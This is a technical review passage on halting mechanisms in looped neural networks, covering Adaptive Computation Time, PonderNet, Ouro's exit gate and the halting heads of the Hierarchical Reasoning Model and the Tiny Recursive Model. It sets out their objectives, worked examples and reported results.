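A fixed number of repeats was enough for both tasks, so the gains over a standard network did not depend on adapting to the input. Fojo and colleagues also say that the fixed network needed fewer repeats than ACT, which is true for addition but not for parity, where the best ACT network averaged 1.81 repeats and the fixed network used two. Small differences in training speed mean little because training times are erratic. On parity, an ACT network with a penalty between the two in the table took 356,000 steps. The fixed network's number of repeats also needs tuning, since two repeats solved parity and failed on addition, but a whole number of repeats is easier to reason about than a penalty.

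A test of textual entailment, in which a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, gave the opposite result. In *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016) used ACT to set how many times the network went back over the two sentences. It took five steps on average and scored 82.7 per cent. With two, four and eight fixed steps it scored 76.2, 81.7 and 81.0. However, the fixed versions were the same trained network stopped at a set step, so they had not been trained to answer at that step. Neumann and colleagues attribute the adaptive version's final gain to the weighted average over steps. They also trained a simpler network without the repeated steps, which scored 83.8 per cent with fewer than half the parameters. They found the penalty hard to set, and its best value changed when they used a different encoder for the sentences.

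### Halting by position in an image

Figurnov, Collins and colleagues applied ACT to residual networks, image classifiers made of many units that each add a correction to the running features. Their 101-layer network has four blocks of 3, 4, 23 and 3 units, and it made separate halting decisions in each block. Because the units have different weights, this is an early-exit network rather than a looped one. If the network stopped early at the start of training, the later units received little training and became useless, so the network kept stopping before it reached them. Graves had not met this problem because every iteration of a looped network trains the same weights.

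To remedy this, they reversed Graves's initial setting. They started the constant in the halting head at −3, which gives scores near 0.05, so the network uses about 21 units of a block at first. They also started from a network already trained without halting.

ACT was compared with fixed networks that used nearly the same amount of computation, built by rounding the average number of units that ACT had used in each block. Choosing one depth for the whole image generally did not improve accuracy. At the setting that used about three quarters of the full network's operations, ACT classified 75.05 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and the fixed network 75.69 per cent. The fixed network was also more accurate at two of the other three settings.

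The spatial version, Spatially Adaptive Computation Time, halts each position in the image separately. A halted position keeps its features while its neighbours continue, so the network can apply fewer layers to the sky than to the bird. At the training resolution, the spatial model that used the least computation only matched its fixed counterpart, with 73.28 per cent accuracy against 73.33. On images larger than those in training, the spatial model was more accurate than the full 101-layer network and used less computation.

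Object detection suits the method better because its images are large and contain a lot of background. The spatial version scored 27.6 on the standard detection measure, using 56 per cent as many operations as the full network to extract features. A fixed 50-layer network scored 25.6 with 47 per cent, and the full network scored 29.2. A straight line between the two fixed networks gives about 26.2 at 56 per cent, so the spatial version scored about 1.4 points higher for the same number of operations. Figurnov and colleagues counted operations, not running time, and skipping scattered positions requires specialised convolution code.

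### The stopping step as a hidden variable

Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, asked what probabilistic model ACT might be approximating. In their version the stopping iteration $z$ is a latent variable, a quantity that the data do not contain and the model must infer. Before seeing any input, the model assigns each $z$ up to the cap a probability proportional to $e^{-\tau z}$, so later stops are less likely. Taking logarithms turns this preference into a penalty of $\tau$ per iteration, and the loss becomes

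$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[ -\log p(y \mid x, z) \big] + \tau\, \mathbb{E}[z].$$

The head's scores give the distribution of $z$ through the same product of survival chances that PonderNet later used. The penalty is now on the expected number of iterations, which is smooth, so the jump disappears. Graves had found that networks kept this penalty low while still relying on a late iteration, by giving that iteration a low probability and a large vector. Random draws prevent this, because a network that draws iteration one 98 per cent of the time has to answer from it each of those times.

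Gradients again cannot pass through the halting decisions, because each is a random yes-or-no draw. Figurnov and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that makes a drawn stopping point more likely when the loss there is low. It worked when a 32-layer network made 21 or 84 halting decisions per image, but accuracy suffered when the network made one decision per position, 1,344 in all. They then replaced each draw with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls close to one end. The output is again a weighted average, but one iteration dominates it, and gradients can pass through the numbers. With 1,344 decisions, these gradients varied about a hundredth as much as those from REINFORCE.

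On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the probabilistic version matched the spatial ACT's balance of accuracy and computation. After training, it could stop at the first score above 0.5 and answer from that iteration alone with almost no change in accuracy. The same rule lowered the ACT models' accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, because their weights had stayed spread over several iterations, contrary to Graves's expectation. Training on a weighted average can therefore produce a network that is less accurate when it answers from a single iteration.

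### Halting in the Universal Transformer

"Universal Transformers" applied ACT to a looped transformer in 2018. It also tested the same looped network with a fixed number of iterations, a comparison that Graves's tests lacked. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, a single network trained on all 20 kinds had an average error of 0.29 per cent with halting and 0.47 per cent without. With a tenth of the training data, the errors were 7.78 per cent with halting and 8.50 per cent without. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, chosen on validation data.

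The number of iterations rose with the difficulty of the question. Tokens averaged 2.3 iterations in tasks that needed one fact from the story, 3.1 with two facts and 3.8 with three. Many tokens in the three-fact stories halted after one or two iterations, while a few ran much longer. These stories were longer and contained more irrelevant sentences, so the head appears to have learned to halt early on those sentences.

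LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, provides a more demanding comparison. The halting network averaged 8.2 iterations, and *Universal Transformers* compares it with networks trained at fixed numbers on either side:

| Network | Perplexity (lower is better) | Correct words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 fixed iterations | 319 | 17% |
| 8 fixed iterations | 202 | 18% |
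| 9 fixed iterations | 239 | 17% |
| Halting, 8.2 on average | 142 | 19% |

Perplexity is lower when the network gives more probability to the right word. Halting lowered it considerably, and the extra iterations do not explain the difference. Halting increased the share of correct words by only one percentage point over the best fixed network. The paper's explanation is that halting may act as a regulariser, a constraint that helps the network generalise. On English-to-German translation, halting made results slightly worse, and the best reported score comes from a network without it.

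### Starting deep and adding the penalty later

The initial setting that Graves recommended can keep a looped transformer from learning. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a single transformer block with ACT and a cap of 18 iterations on very hard Sudoku puzzles. With the constant in the halting head set to zero, the halting scores started near 0.5 and tokens halted after two iterations. Only four of 13 runs learned to solve more than a fifth of the puzzles, even with no penalty on computation. Sapunov argues that the positive value Graves recommended would make this worse. A network that stops too early to solve anything gets no training signal that further iterations would help.

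Changing the starting value to −3, which the image researchers had used, fixed the failed runs that had memory tokens. These tokens are learned vectors that the block processes alongside the puzzle's 81 cells. With one random seed, networks with 8, 16 and 32 memory tokens had each solved about 4 per cent of the puzzles, and with the new starting value they solved between 54 and 58 per cent. Every run without memory tokens failed, whatever the starting value.

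Sapunov's explanation is that the network starts at full depth and learns where it can stop. But the training curves for runs that also had a computation penalty show that the average fell from 18 iterations to between 5 and 7 within about ten training steps, then rose again. The setting clearly helps, but staying deep from the start cannot be the only reason.

The penalty also has to be introduced carefully. In the one run reported, applying a weight of 0.001 from the beginning cut the network to an average of 3.7 iterations, and it solved only 3.8 per cent of puzzles. When Sapunov raised the penalty gradually over the first 20,000 training steps, the network averaged 11.4 iterations, about a third fewer than with no penalty, and accuracy was unchanged at 57 per cent. This is the clearest saving from ACT in a looped transformer among these studies, although the count is an average over tokens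 and the block has to run until the last token halts.

ACT mainly made training more consistent than it was with a fixed 18 iterations. The three ACT runs without a penalty scored between 56.5 and 57.7 per cent. The three fixed runs scored 44.9, 52.0 and 63.4 per cent, so the best single network didn't use halting. Sapunov credits the weighted average, which smooths out differences between iterations, while the fixed network relies on its last state. The step counts fit that explanation. Without a penalty, the ACT networks ran about 17 of the 18 iterations, so early stopping can't have been what helped them.

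### What recent looped language models keep

In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build looped language models with forms of attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information, that need less compute. The version of ACT they describe has the same head, accumulated scores, threshold and penalty as Graves's, and halts each token separately, as the Universal Transformer does. But the models they pre-trained don't use ACT and instead run four iterations on every token.

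They give three reasons. Training was unstable, with sudden shifts in the average number of iterations. Small changes in the penalty made the network halt either every token after one iteration or no token before the cap. And when tokens in a batch halt at different times, the hardware either waits for the slowest token or needs special code, so using fewer iterations may not make the network run faster. Deng and colleagues say that Ouro's developers reported the same instabilities and that their own preliminary experiments reproduced them, but they publish no accuracy or speed figures for halting.

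ALBERT set a precedent for keeping the loop and dropping the halting head when it scaled up the Universal Transformer's shared layers, as *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* points out. Ouro kept a trained halting head, its exit gate, but dropped ACT's averaging of outputs. The gate learns from each iteration's separate loss, an approach that began with PonderNet.

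## Training on a weighted average of losses: PonderNet and its successors

PonderNet kept the kind of halting head that ACT uses and changed what training scores. Instead of one loss on the averaged output, it uses a per-step loss. If $\ell_t$ is the loss of the prediction made after iteration $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability of stopping there, the training loss is

$$L = \sum_{t} p_t\, \ell_t + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{\pi_t}.$$

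The first term is the expected loss when the network draws its stopping iteration at random from $p$, as PonderNet does after training. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the stopping distribution $p$ is from a fixed distribution $\pi$, called the prior. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal.

### One right step and one wrong step

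Suppose the correct output is 1. The first iteration outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the head gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With squared error, the two ways of averaging give different losses and different corrections:

| | Loss on the averaged output (ACT) | Average of the losses (PonderNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Upward push on the first output (right) | 0.32 | 0 |
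| Upward push on the second output (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Fall in loss per unit of probability moved to iteration 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The averaged output is 0.8, so ACT's loss can be reduced by raising either output. Most of the push falls on the first one, which is already correct, and moves it above 1 to make up for the second. PonderNet's loss leaves the correct output alone and corrects the wrong one five times as strongly. For squared error, the gap between the two losses is exactly the spread of the outputs around their average $\bar{y}$:

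$$\sum_t p_t (y_t - y)^2 = (\bar{y} - y)^2 + \sum_t p_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2.$$

ACT's loss lacks the last term, so it can be zero even when the output at every iteration is wrong. For example, if the target is 1, outputs of 0 and 2 with equal weights average to the target, but a network that stops at either iteration gives a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in looped language models that average states instead of outputs. When they ran all eight iterations but predicted from the last state alone, models trained on the averaged state got worse by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte (prediction loss per byte of text). Models trained with a per-step loss did not get worse. For comparison, their smallest and largest models, with 140 million and 1.3 billion parameters, differed by 0.24 bits per byte.

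A per-step loss is harder to compute when a network contains several loops in a row. ACT passes one averaged state from each loop to the next, but with PonderNet each loop could stop at any iteration. Banino and colleagues note that the number of cases to score therefore grows exponentially with the number of loops. They recommend making one halting decision for a whole input instead of one for each element of a sequence.

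### What the prior does

PonderNet's prior is geometric. It is the distribution that results from stopping with the same probability $\lambda$ at every iteration, so $\pi_t$ is proportional to $(1-\lambda)^{t-1}$ up to the cap. Without a cap, its mean is $1/\lambda$, so a designer who expects about five iterations to be right can set $\lambda$ to 0.2. A low cap reduces the mean. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a cap of 20, it is about 7 instead of 10.

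According to Banino and colleagues, the KL term pulls the average number of iterations towards the prior's mean and also encourages the network to keep some probability on every iteration. Writing the term out for a geometric prior separates these two effects:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}[t]\, \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} \;-\; H(p) + \text{constant}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

The first part is a fixed penalty per expected iteration, like the one in the probabilistic version of ACT from 2017. The second part rewards entropy, $H(p)$, which is high when the probability is spread over many iterations. The geometric prior therefore does penalise steps, although Banino and colleagues present their penalty as an alternative to minimising the number of steps. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the $\beta$ of 0.01 that they used, the penalty is about 0.002 per iteration. When the loss is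 a cross-entropy, it is in the same units as the KL term, so an extra iteration has to reduce the loss by about 0.002 to be worthwhile, leaving the entropy reward aside.

The weight $\beta$ determines how closely the head follows the losses. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop While Learning to Predict*, had used a similar objective a year before PonderNet, with the entropy reward but no price on iterations. They worked out which stopping distribution is best if the losses are held fixed. With a prior included, their result becomes

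$$p_t^{*} \propto \pi_t\, e^{-\ell_t/\beta}.$$

Suppose one iteration's loss is 0.05 lower than another's. With $\beta = 0.01$, this difference multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^5$, or about 150. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 1.6, and with $\beta = 1$ it is 1.05. A weak penalty thus lets small differences in loss dominate the distribution, while a strong one keeps it close to the prior. A real head can only approximate the formula, because the losses depend on the correct answer, which is not one of its inputs.

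### PonderNet's results in 2021

Banino and colleagues first repeated Graves's parity task with a small recurrent network and a cap of 20 steps. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT while running fewer steps, and it also worked on inputs with more nonzero elements than those used in training. ACT solved the task at only a few values of its penalty, and its results varied widely between training runs. PonderNet failed only at $\lambda = 0.9$, where the prior's mean is 1.1 steps. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it used about three steps, far fewer than the prior's mean.

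The PonderNet paper concludes from this that the method is robust to the choice of prior. But $\beta$ was 0.01 throughout, so the prior had little influence once the iterations differed in accuracy. The experiment is evidence that the method is robust to $\lambda$ when the penalty is weak, and does not show how sensitive it is to $\beta$.

On the bAbI questions, a looped transformer with PonderNet had an average error of 0.15 per cent, compared with the 0.29 per cent published for the Universal Transformer with ACT. Both solved all 20 kinds of question. Banino and colleagues report that their network needed 1,658 steps to solve the tasks, while the Universal Transformer needed 10,161. In the third test, paired associative inference, a network sees pairs of images, A with B and B with C, and must pick the image linked to A through B. PonderNet chose C 97.9 per cent of the time, the Universal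 Transformer 85.6 per cent, and MEMO, a network designed for this task, 98.3 per cent. The PonderNet version had an added memory, however, so halting was not the only difference from the Universal Transformer.

These comparisons made PonderNet the usual starting point for later work, but they do not show that adaptive stopping caused the gains. Banino and colleagues did not compare PonderNet's accuracy with that of a network that repeats its block a fixed number of times, which Fojo and colleagues had found sufficient for parity.

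### The feedback loop

In a per-step loss, the same probabilities choose where to stop and decide how much training each iteration gets. For the weighted loss alone, without the penalty, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_t} \sum_j p_j \ell_j = \ell_t, \qquad \nabla_\theta \sum_j p_j \ell_j = \sum_j p_j \nabla_\theta\, \ell_j,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the block. The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can only move probability between iterations. Moving a little from iteration $u$ to iteration $t$ changes the loss in proportion to $\ell_t - \ell_u$, and gradient descent therefore moves it towards the iteration with the lower loss. By the second formula, the iteration with more probability also has more influence on the block.

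Suppose two iterations both start with a loss of 1.0 and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a round of training lowers each iteration's loss by a tenth of its probability, the losses become 0.94 and 0.96. The first iteration now has the lower loss, so the next update raises its probability, which also gives it a larger share of the training. It gains this advantage because it started with more probability, not because the input made it a better place to stop.

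For the head's actual output, the score $s_t$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial s_t} = P(\text{reach } t)\, \big(\ell_t - C_t\big),$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the weighted prediction loss and $C_t$ is the expected loss if the network continues past iteration $t$. Training raises the score when stopping now is better than continuing. The factor in front means that a head which usually stops early also learns little about its later scores.

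Sharing weights only partly prevents the loop, by having every iteration train the block that all of them use. A loss at iteration eight trains the first seven passes to prepare a useful state for the eighth, but it doesn't require the state after the second pass to contain a readable answer.

Le and colleagues isolated the first half of the loop, the effect of loss weight on accuracy, using a version of the Gemma language model with two iterations. They set the loss weights themselves rather than learning them, keeping the weight at 1 for the second iteration and varying it for the first.

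| Weight on the first iteration's loss | Accuracy at the first iteration | Accuracy at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The extra weight improved the first iteration considerably and barely changed the second. A head that removes nearly all weight from an iteration may therefore make that iteration much less accurate, with almost no gain in the others.

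The loop can run in either direction. Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, describe a drift towards the cap. Later iterations usually have lower losses at first, so training shifts probability towards them. They then receive more training and improve further, until nearly all the probability is on the last one. Kuo and colleagues trained a PonderNet-style head on binary addition and found that it often stopped at almost the same iteration every time, even with an entropy reward of weight 0.01. The outcome depended on the order of the training data, which is consistent with a process that magnifies small early differences. They suggest the feedback loop as a possible explanation but did not test it separately. Their own reinforcement-learning head also became nearly deterministic without an entropy reward.

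PonderNet's failure on parity at $\lambda = 0.9$ is probably another case. At the start of training every iteration is at chance, so the losses barely differ and the prior is the main influence on the stopping distribution. That prior puts less than 1 per cent of the probability on the third iteration, which then gets hardly any training. The loop may also explain why the network with $\lambda = 0.1$ settled at three steps. If all iterations from the third to the twentieth had been equally accurate, the best stopping distribution under that prior would have had a mean of about nine. An early concentration of probability would have left the later iterations less accurate.

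### Weak and strong priors in a language model

Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$ in a 140-million-parameter looped language model capped at eight iterations. Their geometric prior had $\lambda = 0.25$ and a mean of 3.1 iterations. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty was too weak to hold the halting distribution near the prior. The expected number of iterations began near 3.0, then rose to 4.9 after 1,500 training steps, 5.1 after 4,000 and 5.6 after 9,000.

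Forced exits show what this did to the states. The figures are bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Model | 1 iteration | 3 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head, sampled-depth training | 1.382 | 1.242 | 1.216 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 0.01$ | 1.714 | 1.502 | 1.204 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.317 | 1.225 | 1.215 |
| Per-step loss, $\beta = 1.0$ | 1.261 | 1.228 | 1.226 |

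With the weak prior, the model is the best of the four at eight iterations and by far the worst at one and three. A better exit rule could not have fixed this, because the model made no good early predictions to choose from. With $\beta = 0.1$, the early predictions become usable and the last one gets only slightly worse. The advantage over the model without a head is partly because that model's training rarely stopped at three iterations or fewer.

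At $\beta = 1.0$ the first iteration improves further, but the model performs worse at full depth than the others. The head also stops almost every token at the same iteration, so the depth depends little on the input. A useful penalty is strong enough to prevent the feedback loop but not so strong that it overrides the losses.

With one exception, the prior helps only in combination with the per-step loss. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ in models trained on averaged states, predictions after one iteration did not improve. On a second set of training texts, those predictions did improve, but at two to four iterations the stronger prior again helped only models trained with the per-step loss.

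### Breaking the loop

A designer can also protect the training of each iteration directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a looped language model with three exits, in which each iteration had small weight corrections of its own. In one run the gate dropped the middle exit, whose loss rose to about 10 nats. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The remedy replaces each probability in the prediction loss by

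$$(1-\epsilon)\, p_t + \frac{\epsilon}{T},$$

with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $T = 3$. Every iteration then keeps at least 1.7 per cent of the weight, and in the run with this change the middle exit's loss stayed low. The stopping probabilities themselves do not change.

A floor of this kind guarantees every iteration some training, which an entropy reward does not. By the formula for the best distribution, with a $\beta$ of 0.05, an iteration whose loss is 1 nat higher than another's would have only $e^{-20}$ times its probability, about two in a billion. Entropy regularisation works while the losses are still close together, but it gives almost no training to an iteration whose loss is already much higher than the others'.

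Popescu and colleagues train on $\sum_t \pi_t \ell_t$, where the weights $\pi_t$ are the same for every input and do not depend on a halting head. They call this fixed-prior supervision. It trains every iteration, but the network needs a separate way to decide when to stop.

Chen and colleagues trained the network and the head in separate stages. They first trained the network, using the formula above to compute the weights from the actual losses, which depend on the correct answers. Then they froze the network and trained the head to reproduce those weights without access to the answers. An optional last stage trained both together. They expected joint training from the start to be slow and to produce a head that picks the iteration that is most often best, regardless of the input. Ouro's training follows a similar order, but with a joint stage before the frozen one.

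### Ouro's first stage

Ouro, released in 2025, brought the per-step loss to language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its gate gives each token its own stopping distribution. In the first stage, the gate and the language model train together on

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, \ell_t - \beta\, H(p),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss in predicting the next token after iteration $t$. This is PonderNet's objective with a uniform prior, which gives every iteration the same probability $1/T$. The KL divergence from that prior is $\ln T - H(p)$, and $\ln T$ is a constant that has no effect on training. An entropy reward and a uniform prior are therefore the same thing, and the price per iteration disappears.

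Zhu and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that the difficulty of the input, rather than a general preference for short runs, would determine the stopping iteration. They compared it with nine geometric priors in a 776-million-parameter model with four iterations, trained on 20 billion tokens. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss and the smoothest training. The more strongly a geometric prior favoured early stopping, the higher the loss was. This comparison is somewhat biased against such priors, because the loss averages over iterations and they put more weight on the least accurate one. Zhu and colleagues also report that the uniform prior gave better accuracy for the same average number of iterations.

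This seems to conflict with the success of a geometric prior in Wu and colleagues' models, but the two experiments varied different things. Zhu and colleagues changed the shape of the prior and kept $\beta$ fixed, while Wu and colleagues kept the shape and changed $\beta$. Neither compared uniform and geometric priors at several values of $\beta$.

Ouro began training with eight iterations and $\beta = 0.1$. The loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to gradients passing through the same weights many times and amplifying small disturbances. After the first 3 trillion tokens, they reduced the iterations to four and $\beta$ to 0.05. They wanted the lower $\beta$ to reduce the conflict between the prediction loss and the penalty, and to let the gate move further from the uniform prior. They also increased the batch size during training. Because they made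 several changes, the run does not show how much each contributed. With four iterations, the gate also has only three places to stop before the cap.

### Ouro's second stage

The first stage teaches the gate about stopping only through the weighted loss. The second stage freezes the language model and trains the gate on explicit labels. For each token, it measures how much an iteration lowered the loss,

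$$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t),$$

and turns this gain into a target probability of continuing:

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big).$$

The gate's loss is the cross-entropy between the target $w_t$ and the gate's probability of continuing, $1 - s_t$. The target is 0.99 for a gain of 0.1, 0.90 for a gain of 0.05, and 0.50 for a gain of 0.005. The language model's predictions cannot change in this stage, so the feedback loop cannot operate.

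The labels push the gate less strongly towards stopping than towards continuing. When an iteration brings no gain, the target probability of continuing is still $\sigma(-0.25)$, or 0.44, so a gate that matched its labels exactly would never stop with a probability above 0.56. Even at that maximum every time, its accumulated stopping probability would be 0.56 after one iteration, 0.81 after two and 0.92 after three. With a 90 per cent threshold, such a gate would run at least three of the four iterations on every token, so large savings require a lower threshold.

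The label also compares iteration $t$ with the one before it, so the gate learns to continue when the latest iteration helped, on the assumption that the next one will help too. If the second iteration solves a token completely, the label after it still trains the gate to run a third. The first iteration has no earlier one to compare with, so the second-stage loss contains no label for stopping there. At that point the gate can only apply what it has learned from later states, since it uses the same weights at every iteration.

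*CHASE* also trains its exit gates in two stages and takes the first stage from Ouro. This reuse shows that the objective does not depend on the transformer architecture.

### Ouro's accuracy and early exits

Ouro's best-known results come from running all four iterations. Zhu and colleagues report that, at that depth, the two models match standard transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most of their tests. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy when it is forced to exit at different iterations. It covers MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The OlympiadBench results are for a version fine-tuned for reasoning.

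| Iterations | MMLU, base model | OlympiadBench, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the second iteration, and the fourth adds less than one point on either test. An adaptive rule can therefore skip the fourth iteration with little loss of accuracy, but a fixed limit of three gets nearly the same benefit without a gate.

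Zhu and colleagues tested early exits on MMLU by varying the threshold. At an average of 2.5 iterations, the gate from the first stage reached about 64 per cent and the gate with second-stage training 66 per cent. Running a random half of the questions for two iterations and the rest for three would give 63.6 per cent. The second gate beats this by more than two points, but the first is barely better, although the paper describes even the first as substantially better than a fixed number of iterations. The explicit labels therefore account for most of the benefit at this setting. The second gate uses half an iteration fewer on average than running three iterations on every question, and scores about 0.7 points lower.

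A rule without a trained gate, which stops when the state changes by less than a set amount between iterations, came within one or two points of the second gate's accuracy at averages of two to three iterations. All these averages refer to the iteration that supplies the answer, not to measured running time. Outside evaluations of the released gate have been more mixed.

Variable depth also complicated reinforcement learning, which Zhu and colleagues tried on the fine-tuned models, because software for generating text quickly is designed to run the same computation for every token. They first generated text with all four iterations and applied the updates as though the model had exited early, which did not improve performance. Training with a fixed four iterations ran normally but did not improve on the fine-tuned model either. The resulting model still used fewer iterations on some inputs,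 and they could not explain why.

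## Training the head to predict whether the answer is correct

Expected-loss training moves the head's probability towards iterations with lower loss. Puzzles with one right answer allow a simpler training signal. After each iteration, the training program checks the network's current answer against the solution, and the head learns to predict whether they match. At test time the solution is not available, so the network stops when the head predicts that the answer is correct.

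Two small puzzle-solving networks made this approach popular in 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters, which learns each task from about 1,000 examples. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) followed later that year, with a simpler head and at most 7 million parameters on most tasks. Their tasks are hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three examples.

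### Q-learning in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

HRM has a low-level module that updates its state often and a high-level module that updates less often. After a fixed number of these updates, the network decodes an answer from the high-level state, and the head's output determines whether the whole computation runs again. Each run counts as one iteration here, and the cap is usually 16 iterations.

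After every iteration, the training program computes the prediction loss and immediately updates the weights. It then passes the state to the next iteration as a fixed input, so no gradient flows back into earlier iterations. Wang, Li and colleagues call this deep supervision. Every iteration that runs counts equally in the loss, so the head can't reduce an iteration's effect on training by giving it a low probability, though it can still affect training by ending the run.

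The head outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, a value for halting and a value for continuing. It learns them by Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates what each available action will eventually earn. Halting earns 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing immediately, so its target is the better of the two values that the head predicts after the next iteration:

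$$G^{\text{halt}}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad G^{\text{cont}}_t = \max\big(Q^{\text{halt}}_{t+1},\ Q^{\text{cont}}_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $Q$ stands for the head's estimates and $G$ for their targets. At the cap, the target for continuing is $Q^{\text{halt}}_{t+1}$. The training loss for an iteration is the ordinary prediction loss plus the cross-entropy between estimates and targets. The network stops when its estimate for halting exceeds its estimate for continuing, or when it reaches the cap.

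### Why halting and continuing tie

Suppose a network solves a puzzle at the third iteration and keeps the right answer from then on. The exact values are:

| Iteration | Answer | Value of halting | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 1 |

From the third iteration on, the two values tie, because the reward for a correct answer is 1 whenever the network stops. The network halts only if the halting value is strictly larger, so with perfect estimates from the head it would run to the cap. The values also tie, at 0, on a puzzle that the network never solves.

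A small penalty per iteration would break both ties. If each extra iteration carried a penalty of 0.01, continuing from the third would have a value of 0.99 and the network would stop. On the unsolvable puzzle, continuing would have a negative value, so the network would halt immediately. HRM has no such penalty, so continuing is never worth less than halting as long as right answers stay right. Exact values favour an early stop only where further iterations might make a right answer wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the resulting decisions as nearly optimal, which may be true of accuracy, but their objective does not reward saving computation.

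HRM nevertheless stops early, probably because the errors in its estimates help it decide when to stop. On a solved puzzle, the target for halting is 1, while the target for continuing comes from the head's own sigmoid outputs, which are always below 1. If the larger of the head's two values at the next step is 0.97, training pulls the halting value towards 1 and the continuing value towards 0.97. On an unsolved puzzle, the halting target is 0 and the continuing target is slightly above 0. The network therefore tends to stop on solved puzzles and continue on unsolved ones, but the gap that triggers the stop shrinks as the estimates improve.

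Training also imposes a random minimum number of iterations. With a set probability, the program draws the minimum uniformly from 2 up to the cap, and otherwise the minimum is 1. If that probability were one in ten and the cap 16, the drawn minimum would average 9, so the network would run 1.8 iterations on average even if the head always signaled a halt after the first.

Wang, Li and colleagues added this rule to encourage longer runs. Without it, the later iterations would train almost entirely on puzzles that the head had not classified as solved. The forced runs add solved puzzles, on which the prediction loss trains the network to keep a correct answer unchanged. This is useful if the network will run all its iterations at test time, but it also brings the values of halting and continuing closer to equal.

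### The Tiny Recursive Model's yes-or-no label

The target for continuing depends on the head's output after the next iteration, so HRM needs a second pass through the network for every weight update. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed the continuing value from TRM. The head outputs one number $q_t$, and its loss is the binary cross-entropy

$$-\,c_t \ln \sigma(q_t) - (1 - c_t)\ln\big(1 - \sigma(q_t)\big),$$

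where $c_t$ is 1 if the current answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. During training, the network stops working on a puzzle when $\sigma(q_t)$ exceeds 0.5.

On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, TRM solved 87.4 per cent with this head and 86.1 per cent with HRM's Q-learning. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider the difference significant, so the head's benefit is that it needs one pass per update instead of two. HRM solved 55.0 per cent of the same puzzles, but the head doesn't explain that gap. TRM's score fell to 56.5 per cent when it used HRM's shortcut of sending gradients through only the last two updates.

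The label is all or nothing, so a Sudoku grid with 80 of its 81 cells right gets the same label as one with 20 right. The head therefore learns the probability that the current answer is fully correct, not the probability that another iteration would help. A grid that the next iteration will solve and one that the network will never solve both get the label 0.

### A head that saves training time

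In both networks, the head is mainly useful for deciding when training should move on to another puzzle. When the network halts on a puzzle, a new one takes its place in the batch. Every puzzle would otherwise stay for 16 iterations, but Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM averages fewer than two on Sudoku-Extreme. Even with the second pass that Q-learning requires in each iteration, the average is under four passes per puzzle.

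With the time saved, the network can train on more puzzles in the same number of updates. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed halting from TRM, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly, probably because the network spent too long on the same examples. The effect was smaller for HRM on ARC-AGI. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind that test, reports that training with learned halting did only a few percentage points better than training with a fixed 16 iterations.

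At test time, the released versions of both networks normally ignore the head and run all 16 iterations. For TRM, the reason is accuracy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out that running all 16 in HRM also keeps every batch the same shape. The headline accuracies of both models therefore come from a fixed number of iterations and provide little evidence of how well the head works as an exit rule.

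### Does halting help at test time?

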